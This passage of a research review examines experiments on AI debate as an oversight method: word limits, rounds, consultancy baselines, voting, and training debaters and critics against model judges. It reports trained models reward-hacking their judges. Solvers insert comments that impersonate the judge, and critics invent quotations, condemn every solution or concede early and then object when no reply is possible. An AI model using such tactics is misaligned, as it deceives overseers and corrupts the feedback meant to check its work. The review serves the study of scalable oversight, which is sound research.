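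The same goes for experiments with human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The debaters spoke in turn. The researchers added rhetorical tricks to most of the debates, and these moved judgments by 8.6 points on average towards the side that used them. One trick changed where information appeared in an argument to exploit anchoring, people's tendency to lean towards the first information they receive. It moved judgments by 9.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect could be due to chance.

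The experiment can't show whether speaking order affected the judges, because it had only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the culprit was easier to identify in the two stories where that side spoke first, judges would be more accurate in those stories even if order had no effect. Generating each debate a second time with the other side speaking first would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

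## Does debate beat a single adviser only because the judge reads more?

If every turn has the same word limit, two debaters write twice as much as one consultant. The judge of a debate then reads more argument and probably sees more evidence, so judges could be right more often with debate even if the debaters' opposition added nothing. Much of the case for debate rests on its lead over consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' final tests, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges were right in 76% and 54%.

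### The same 900 words

Khan and colleagues controlled for this by giving the consultant a longer turn.

| Three rounds of | Turns | Limit per turn | Most argument the judge can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 6 | 150 words | 900 words |
| Consultancy, same limit | 3 | 150 words | 450 words |
| Consultancy, doubled limit | 3 | 300 words | 900 words |

These are maximum lengths. The prompts asked for 100 words from a debater and 200 from a consultant, so either kind of transcript would have about 600 words of argument if the models complied.

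Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers ran a series of small experiments with human judges. In the first five, the consultant got no extra words. Experiment 6 was the first to double the consultant's word limit, which the researchers said they did to rule out the possibility that debate wins because its transcripts are longer. It used 16 questions and 318 judgements. Debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every experiment in the series that compared the two.

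Experiment 6 is weak evidence on its own because it used only 16 questions, so accuracy falls by about six points if every judge is fooled on one of them. The final test kept the same limits and is stronger evidence, with 953 judgements on 47 questions. Debate's lead over a single adviser was significant when the judge only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and, less clearly, when the judge could question the models (p = 0.048).

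In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Both formats allowed 1,500 characters per round, but consultancies ran for more rounds, so judges had up to about 4,000 characters of argument in an average debate and 6,000 in an average consultancy. The long consultancies may have been the difficult ones, but extra reading can't explain debate's lead if the debate judges had less to read.

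### What equal length leaves unequal

Even with 900 words of argument each, the two transcripts differ because static consultancy includes the questions that GPT-4-Turbo asks the consultant between rounds, while static debate has none. This makes the consultancy transcript slightly longer, which works against debate. The lack of questions probably didn't hurt debate. When Khan and colleagues let judges question the debaters, human judges were exactly as accurate as before and model judges became less accurate.

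A debate also involves more best-of-16 selections than a consultancy, six instead of three. Counting the spare candidates for the length filter, the models write 288 candidates of about 100 words for a debate and 144 of about 200 words for a consultancy. That is roughly 28,800 words in both cases, but the debate gets one selection for every 100 words instead of every 200.

If the consultant also had six candidate arguments to choose from, debate's lead would probably grow. As Khan and colleagues raised the number of candidates, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

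The length limit counts all words, quoted or not. A debate and a consultancy of equal length can therefore contain different amounts of the story, and almost certainly different parts of it. A consultant defending a wrong answer quotes the passages that seem to fit and leaves out the ones that don't. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant has none to show or is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

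An experimenter could give the judge the same number of words of verified quotation in debate as with a single adviser. The passages would still differ, but there is no reason to remove that difference, because it is one of the benefits debate is supposed to bring.

### Rounds and words increase together

Experiments that vary the number of rounds have the same problem, because with a fixed word limit per turn, each extra round also adds text. The table shows how long a debater's turn can be for a given number of rounds and total length.

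| Rounds | Turns | Words per turn in a 900-word transcript | Words per turn in an 1,800-word transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 450 | 900 |
| 3 | 6 | 150 | 300 |
| 6 | 12 | 75 | 150 |

Going from three rounds to six at 150 words per turn doubles the transcript from 900 to 1,800 words. Any change in accuracy could come from the extra exchanges or from the extra reading.

Khan and colleagues' test of one to six rounds may not separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of more reading. They mention no change in the word limit. If it stayed at 150, the judge read at most 300 words after one round and 1,800 after six. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell after the second round, and another of their experiments suggests that length alone may have been enough to cause this. They added example debates with the correct verdicts to the judge's prompt, which increased the reading but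 not the number of rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell as they added more examples, while GPT-4-Turbo gained about six points from a few. This evidence is only suggestive, because the examples may have confused GPT-3.5-Turbo in some other way.

A flat result is ambiguous too. If replies raise the judge's accuracy by three points and the extra text lowers it by three, accuracy stays level and neither effect shows. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of one round with three can't rule this out unless the shorter debates had proportionally longer turns.

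Adding rounds while keeping the total at 900 words avoids the extra reading but shortens each turn. Six rounds would leave 75 words per turn, barely above the 70-word minimum that Khan and colleagues set. Part of every turn is overhead, such as restating a position or identifying the claim it answers. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to stop writing "In summary" in closing summaries because it wasted words. If the overhead is 25 words per turn, three rounds of 150-word turns contain 750 words of argument, while six rounds of 75-word turns contain only 600. Short turns may also leave no room to quote a long passage and explain it.

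To separate rounds from words, an experimenter has to vary both. The smallest version has four conditions, three or six rounds combined with 900 or 1,800 words in total, using the same questions, debaters and judge throughout. These accuracies are invented to show how to read the results:

| | 900 words in total | 1,800 words in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 78% | 74% |
| 6 rounds | 80% | 76% |

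An experimenter who added rounds while keeping turns at 150 words would compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. Accuracy would fall from 78% to 76%, so extra rounds would seem slightly harmful. The full table shows that extra rounds raise accuracy by two points at either total length, while the extra text lowers it by four.

Detecting effects this small takes many questions. Khan and colleagues used 400 questions per condition for their model judges, which would give a 95% margin of error of about four points on the effect of rounds. The margin would be smaller to the extent that the same questions are easy or hard in every condition. Reliably detecting a two-point effect could still take well over a thousand questions, or several debates per question.

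The design would be more informative if every condition contained the same amount of quotation, say 300 words. The extra 900 words would then be pure argument, so a gain from longer transcripts could not come from the judge seeing more of the story. Running a consultancy at both lengths would also show whether a single adviser benefits from more space. If consultancy improved from 900 to 1,800 words and debate did not, some of debate's advantage at short lengths would come from two debaters using a small number of words more efficiently.

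### Hearing both sides or hearing them reply

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each debater can respond to the other. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael separated the effects of these two differences in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters and consultants were versions of Llama3-8B, a small open model, trained to persuade the judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. Each side gave two speeches about a QuALITY story.

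They trained the judge partly because models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. They also point out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, because even if it believes every honest consultant, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones to reach 90% agreement. More text from the same consultant doesn't fix this unless it makes the judge more sceptical.

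Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches by one consultant. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer separately, and the experimenter averages the two scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

| Format | Speeches the judge reads | Judge accuracy | On easier questions | On harder questions |
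|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2, for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4, in two separate readings | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 4, in one reading | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 4, in one reading, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training, tested on 433 questions. A question counts as easier if the model chose to defend the correct answer before it was trained to win debates.

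Ensembling helps because it compares how convinced the judge is by each case, so the judge's excess trust in the two consultants largely cancels out. Suppose the judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after reading the case for it, and the wrong answer a 70% chance after reading the case for that one. In single consultancy, the judge believes whichever consultant it reads and is right half of the time. In ensembled consultancy, the right answer gets 80% from one reading and 30% from the other, an average of 55%, so the judge picks it.

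Debate beat single consultancy by nine points but double consultancy by only two. Of the seven-point difference between the two forms of consultancy, four points came from scoring both cases and three from reading them side by side. The replies and any other differences between debaters and consultants account for the remaining two points of debate's lead.

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easier and harder questions, but its lead over double consultancy was 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Replies may therefore matter more when the answer is less obvious. But only about a third of the questions, roughly 147, were in the harder group, so the 3.7 points amount to about five questions.

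The last two points may not come from replies. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to debate for a single turn, which leaves no chance to reply. One-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy differ only in how the models were trained, since in both the judge reads one speech for each answer. Judges were still more accurate with the debate-trained models throughout the second half of training. This suggests that learning to argue against an opponent changes what the models write, even when they can't reply.

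Equal numbers of speeches also don't guarantee equal evidence. For the fully trained consultant, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech had already appeared in the first. Two such consultants therefore give the judge little more evidence in four speeches than they would in two.

The one-turn debates also allow a comparison with the same number of speeches. Each has two speeches, like a two-turn single consultancy, whereas the debates in the table have four. Judges were as accurate on one-turn debates as on two-turn ones, so they reached roughly 77% accuracy after one speech for each answer, against 68% after two speeches for the same answer. The comparison is approximate because the one-turn debaters came from a separate training run and the speeches may have differed in length. Judges were also about as accurate after one speech from a consultant as after two, so giving the single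 consultant four speeches would probably not have closed the gap.

These findings are from one reading task and a small debater model. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that replies may have made so little difference because the debaters didn't produce meaningful rebuttals or because the judge didn't benefit from them. A stronger debater might make the gap between double consultancy and debate much larger. To test whether replies matter, experimenters should compare debate with double consultancy, because a lead over single consultancy could come entirely from the judge hearing the other side.

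### Discussion compared with voting

Research on multi-agent discussion has a similar confound. Models that discuss a question produce several answers, and a majority vote over several answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, even without discussion. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If it answers three times and its errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If three copies of the model reach 78% after a discussion, they have done no better than a vote, although they score eight points higher than a single model.

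Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this by separating the effect of having several answers from the effect of communication between models. Across seven benchmarks, a majority vote raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 62.0% to 72.4% for a second model, without any model reading another's answer. They conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains previously credited to discussion.

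*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion beat voting only slightly on average, with many of its wins and losses on individual questions cancelling out. It also notes that several early papers on multi-agent debate did not give the alternatives the same amount of computation.

Models can also use extra computation to revise their own answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three rounds of discussion clearly beat a single answer, but so did every other condition with several rounds, including a control labelled "noise". On a hard set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% when it corrected its own answers in isolation and 60.7% when it discussed them with copies of itself (p < 0.001). Isolated self-correction did at least as well as discussion for all three models tested on those questions.

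*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) varied rounds and group size separately on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. With three models, going from one round to ten lowered accuracy. With three rounds, going from one model to ten raised it, much as sampling more answers for a vote does. Both series end with 30 contributions, so the amount of discussion can't explain why accuracy fell in one and rose in the other. Each added model brings an answer of its own, while an added round mostly gives the same models more of each other's text to react to.

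Khan and colleagues saw something similar when the judge knew as much as the debaters. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks and did worse than a single model on nine, though the single model's score was the best of four prompting methods, which favours it somewhat. The researchers suggest that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge.

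In the reading task, voting can't replace debate so easily, because the judge hasn't read the story and guessing ten times doesn't change that. Khan and colleagues instead had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy in debates by four points, but voting lowered accuracy in consultancies by up to half a point. Repeated verdicts help when the judge is usually right and makes occasional mistakes, but not when a dishonest consultant misleads it every time.

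## What changes when debaters are trained under the protocol?

Most of the debaters described so far were existing models following a prompt. A prompted model argues in much the same way whatever the rules are, so changing a rule may have little effect. In training, a model writes many versions of an argument, receives a higher reward for the versions that win, and learns to write more like them. If a rule allows a trick that fools the judge, the model is likely to learn it.

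Suppose a judge favours longer arguments, and a prompted debater writes about 90 words whether the limit is 150 or 1,000. An experiment comparing the two limits will find no difference. During training, longer versions of each argument win slightly more often, so the debater learns to write up to the limit. The limit then determines how much the judge's bias distorts the verdicts.

### One speech each

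Early attempts to train debaters used very short debates. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY stories. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the opponent's. Anthropic's models had previously failed to engage with their opponents and lacked the coherence for several rounds, but Radhakrishnan hoped they could still write strong opening statements that answered the most obvious objections in advance.

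The judge read both speeches and scored the two answers. The winning debater's reward was the difference between the scores, and the losing debater lost the same amount. In a second version, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers. The table shows the judge's accuracy on 500 questions not used in training, averaged over debaters of different strengths.

| Training steps | Judge reads the debate | Judge sees only the question and answers |
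|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge without the debate did not improve on new questions, so the 4.6-point gain in the other column came from the judge getting better at reading debates. For any one version of the judge, accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' strength, so the gain is not evidence that stronger debaters make the judge more accurate.

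Radhakrishnan set no limit on quoting. He monitored how much the debaters quoted and planned to penalise them if they began copying out the story, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant.

Training could still teach these debaters to argue against an opponent, even though they couldn't reply to each other. The NYU Alignment Research Group, which also began with one-speech debates, pointed out that a debater can learn to anticipate objections because its reward depends on how its speech compares with its opponent's, whereas a consultant's reward depends on its speech alone. The group also found that, before training, its open models often ran out of space without reaching their main argument, and some opened with "Good morning, judge". Fine-tuning on about 100 transcripts of human debates made them briefer and more combative.

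### Two speeches and self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the NYU researchers switched to two simultaneous rounds. Their Llama3-8B model debated copies of itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches and the debate continued separately from each, so two rounds produced four transcripts for the judge to score.

Each first speech received the average of the scores the judge gave the debater's side in the two transcripts that contained it. If the judge gave that side 80% and 60% in the transcripts that began with speech X, and 50% and 40% in those that began with speech Y, then X scored 70% and Y 45%, and the model learned to prefer X. A first speech was therefore rewarded partly for the second speech it led to, which can't happen in a one-speech debate.

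Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four points, although the researchers never gave the debaters the correct answers and the judge stayed the same. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% less, though the consultant's drop was barely significant. Quoting stayed level in Radhakrishnan's runs, so experimenters can't know before training whether they will need a quote limit.

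What the debaters learned also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Across training checkpoints, their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

### A solver, a critic and an unchanging judge

In these experiments, training made debaters better at arguing for assigned answers. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues asked whether training produced better answers. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts as judge serve as the reward. RLAIF risks reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

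The task was a set of mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, split evenly between training and validation. The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

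The researchers compared three protocols: A (solution only), AB (solution and critique) and ABA (solution, critique and rebuttal). One model played both solver and critic, and neither the judge nor the other player could see a player's reasoning. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In ABA, the rebuttal earned the same reward as the solution. The penalty for exceeding the word limit grew in proportion to the excess.

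For each problem, the training procedure picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to the end. So in AB, about half of the training went into solutions and half into critiques. Another run had no judge and rewarded the solver for matching the reference answer, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With TP and FP as the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN as the numbers of incorrect and correct ones that it rejects:

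```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after learning to fool the judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

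The reward rises by a third although the solver is no better at mathematics. Like macro-F1, the MCC penalises a judge for approving nearly everything.

### What the critic prevented

When the solver worked alone, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily during training, and accuracy on the validation problems rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

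| Training | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, solution only | 72.6% |
| AB, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's feedback and perfect feedback, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because several answers to the same problem aren't independent evidence. They consider the stability more important than the height of the peak. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and developers who need debate won't have one.

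Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, which shows that the judge was rewarding them. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert such comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

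Slower learning could have caused part of the delay in hacking. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of the training examples taught the solver to write solutions. Slower learning probably doesn't explain everything, since the solver's habits differed in kind as well as in timing.

Critics trained with the honest prompt and critics trained with the adversarial one ended up behaving the same way, so the critic's reward mattered more than its instructions. Both often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they either pointed to steps the solver had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. An experiment that prompted critics without training them would have measured an effect of the instructions that training later erased.

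### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. This also ruins the solver's training, because if the judge rejects nearly every solution, the solver gets about the same reward for a correct answer as for a wrong one.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all restored the balance. Learning curves and peak accuracies were similar across the limits, so the researchers pooled the runs. The exact limit seems to matter little in this range, though one or two runs per limit are too few to detect a small difference. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy did not drop.

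The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error, particularly to a judge who can't solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate leads to judge hacking unless some rule restrains the players, and that finding a less restrictive rule is an important problem.

Shortening the solver's text did not help in the same way. In another test without a critic, the researchers made the solver write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary A and then fell faster. The researchers suspect the solver put less effort into the mathematics because it had to follow the format.

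The researchers also trained critics on the correct answers. A critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard for it to change.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

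In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, ABA did no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues thought a judge that could not work out the answers itself might rely more on the exchange, so they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words.

With this weakened judge, MCC was most stable in ABA, less stable in AB and least stable in A. Validation accuracy was also highest in ABA, followed by AB and then A. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critique.

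Judging from the transcripts, this may be because the critic in AB mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. In ABA the solver could answer, and the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. But the rebuttals also contained text in capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic, which was not what the researchers had hoped for.

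Besides adding a turn, ABA lets the solver speak last and gives the judge up to 150 more words to read than AB. About a third of its training examples are for the solution, compared with half in AB, and this could itself slow down hacking. A four-turn version, ABAB, would show whether the benefit comes from a longer exchange or from the solver speaking last.

### When the critic speaks last

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on such a four-turn version. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this concurrent work, report that the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

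| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | similar to a competition for strong students | harder part of MATH, an easier set |
| Turns | 2 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Last speaker | critic (2 turns) or solver (3 turns) | critic |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words per critique or rebuttal | 768 tokens per piece of reasoning or argument |

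With the weaker judge, training with two-turn or four-turn debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. But the judge got worse during training. In the four-turn version, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. With a stronger judge, the same trend appeared more slowly.

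The four-turn critic learned to exploit speaking last. In its first turn it agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the solver nothing to rebut, and in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply, it declared the solution incorrect. Prompted debaters can do the same whenever they speak last, but they have no training incentive to discover the tactic.

The solver could still improve, because training depends on correct solutions earning more reward than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the solver learns to be correct even though it usually loses. But the judge's verdicts are then a poor guide to whether an individual answer can be trusted. Two possible remedies are to have both players write their final statements simultaneously and to penalise the critic when the solver exposes a groundless objection.

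Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and judges could already assess the solutions, so there was little left to learn. They think the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. Kenton and colleagues' own models were more capable and had room to improve at both solving and criticising.

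The word limit may matter as much. A limit of 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, about four times the longest critique Kenton and colleagues allowed. They saw the same kind of failure when they gave the critic no limit, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to. The four-turn findings also come from a single training run per protocol, and nobody has trained the same models under both sets of rules.

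### Testing the rules before training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the direction of training with best-of-N sampling. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which comes to about 52,500 texts and costs around $500 per question. The debaters were mainly copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker model scored each exchange.

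With all the scores in hand, the researchers could make the solver or the critic stronger independently. Suppose two solutions receive these scores from the judge after three different critiques:

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Solution Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The solver would choose X against an ordinary critic, because X has the better average, but Y against a critic that always picks its strongest attack. The study measured how often the chosen solution was correct on 28 questions from programming contests, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

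On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, a small version of reward hacking. Adding a critic countered this on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but on proofs it lowered accuracy and the solver won more often.

A control condition also tested whether the extra turns helped only by adding text. It gave a solver without a critic as much additional reasoning as the longest exchange contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on proofs the solver gained more from thinking longer than from the exchange.

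Strengthening the critic added almost nothing, though a stronger critique clearly helped on one programming problem. A token starts in the middle of a line of three points and moves to a random neighbour at each step, and the program has to give the average number of steps it takes to visit both ends. The submitted formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. One critic miscalculated the answer as 6 and decided that the formula had matched by accident, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another miscalculated it as 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The second critic reached the right verdict with a wrong number, so a critique can help a judge who doesn't check it, but only by luck.

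### Does the critic have to learn too?

Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that developers can save the cost of training a critic by prompting one instead, because its estimates were too noisy to detect small gains from training and the questions may have been too easy. The prompted critic was also better than a single critique, since each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from this averaging and little from choosing the harshest ones.

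Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary training runs that debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a generator together with a critic on factual writing and code, and found that critics that kept learning were more effective than fixed ones.

Experiments that train debaters and those that use best-of-N sampling may disagree because best-of-N can choose only among arguments that the original model already writes. Over thousands of training steps, a solver can move towards errors that a fixed critic never catches. Training can also spread a habit, such as the solver's impersonation of the judge, across all problems, while best-of-N treats each question separately.

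### What happens to the null results on rounds

Some of the earlier null results still hold after debaters are trained. The two-speech debaters on QuALITY gained nothing from their second speech, and a rebuttal did not help the standard judge on mathematics. In both cases the judge did reasonably well without the extra turn.

The results with a weakened judge go the other way, and they also differ from Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as rounds increased. Kenton and colleagues' judge could see the whole problem and read at most three turns, two of them with short limits, whereas Khan and colleagues' judge could not see the story and read up to twelve turns. A weak judge may benefit from one reply but lose track of a long exchange.

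Earlier tests also differ in that they measured how often a judge is right about arguments that already exist. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, but they add in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, that this does not show that rebuttals are useless in training.

For example, suppose that before training, 2% of critiques of correct solutions contain an invented quotation. The judge believes it in AB, but not in ABA, where the solver can point out that the quotation is false. The two formats would then differ by at most two points, which most experiments are too small to detect. If training then rewards the trick until half of the critiques contain it, the judge will reject half of the correct solutions in AB but still accept them in ABA. Experimenters can look for such effects before a training run by checking whether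 a rebuttal changes the verdict on the critiques that win most often, instead of on typical ones.

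## Why do most studies leave these settings fixed?

Experimenters vary the format of debates mostly in side experiments with model judges, and their main results usually come from a single format. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true after two copies of GPT-4o argued about them. Every debate had three rounds. The table compares 13 studies, with a dash where a setting does not apply or is uncertain.

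| Study | Rounds | Turn style | Limit per turn | Quote limit | Order balancing | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 (two papers) | 1, then 2 | — | — | — | — | none within a paper |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | judge decides | simultaneous openings, then in turn | 750 characters | 250 characters per turn | random | none |
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | 1 | simultaneous | — | none | — | none |
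| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | simultaneous | 150 words | none beyond the word limit | both orders (models), random (people) | rounds, words |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | simultaneous | 150 words | — | both orders in most runs | rounds, turn style, order |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | simultaneous | — | — | — | rounds |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | 2 or 4 turns | both | — | — | — | turns, turn style |
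| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | A, then B, then judge | — | — | — | none |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | both | about 200 words | — | swapped texts or openers | turn style |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | sequential | — | — | solver always first | rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | 1 to 3 turns | sequential | 50, 100 or 150 words, none on solutions | — | solver always first | turns, words |
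| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | 2 or 4 turns | sequential | 768 tokens | — | solver always first | turns |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | simultaneous | 100 words | — | swapped texts | none |

Eight of the 13 studies varied at least one setting. Five used human judges, and of those only Khan and colleagues tested a setting on people, comparing short and long arguments in a pilot. None of the 13 compared different quote limits. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran every combination of two settings, while the others mostly changed one at a time.

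### Human judges are expensive

Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. They recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the best 21. In the final test, each judge received 47 questions over four weeks. A person can't judge the same question twice, because they would remember it, so the 21 judges could provide at most 987 judgements, of which the researchers collected 953.

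They needed these judgements for four protocols: debate and consultancy, each with and without a human judge asking questions during the exchange. That left about five judgements for each question under each protocol. Testing a second number of rounds under every protocol would have reduced that number to two or three, or required new questions when the seven pilots had already used 144 others.

Carro and colleagues asked each participant to judge only one debate or consultancy, so that one debate could not influence how they judged the next. Their 507 participants therefore gave 507 final judgements across five experiments, or about 100 per experiment. With 100 people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 14 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a very large effect, but reliably detecting a five-point difference between one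 round and three would have required about 1,500 people in each group.

Rahman and colleagues needed judges with strong views on COVID-19, half in line with the scientific consensus and half sceptical of it, and screened 650 candidates to find 68. These judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies at about 11 minutes each, or roughly 164 hours of judging. Testing a second debate format on the same scale would have added about 82 hours, and more if the new format had extra rounds to read.

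### Model judges are much cheaper

The price of human judging can't be the whole explanation, because experimenters who use model judges don't vary the settings freely either, even though their experiments can be inexpensive. For a course project, Fleming reran a small version of Khan and colleagues' experiment with their published code in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. He used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, without best-of-N sampling, and tested six protocols on 40 questions. This took about four hours and cost around $60.

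| Protocol | Correct verdicts out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 16 |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 39 |
| Debate | 33 |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 |
| Judge alone, with the story | 34 |

The two consultancy rows average 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%. With 40 questions, the margin of error on the debate result is about 12 points, so an experiment of this size can show that debate beats having no help but is too small to compare two debate formats.

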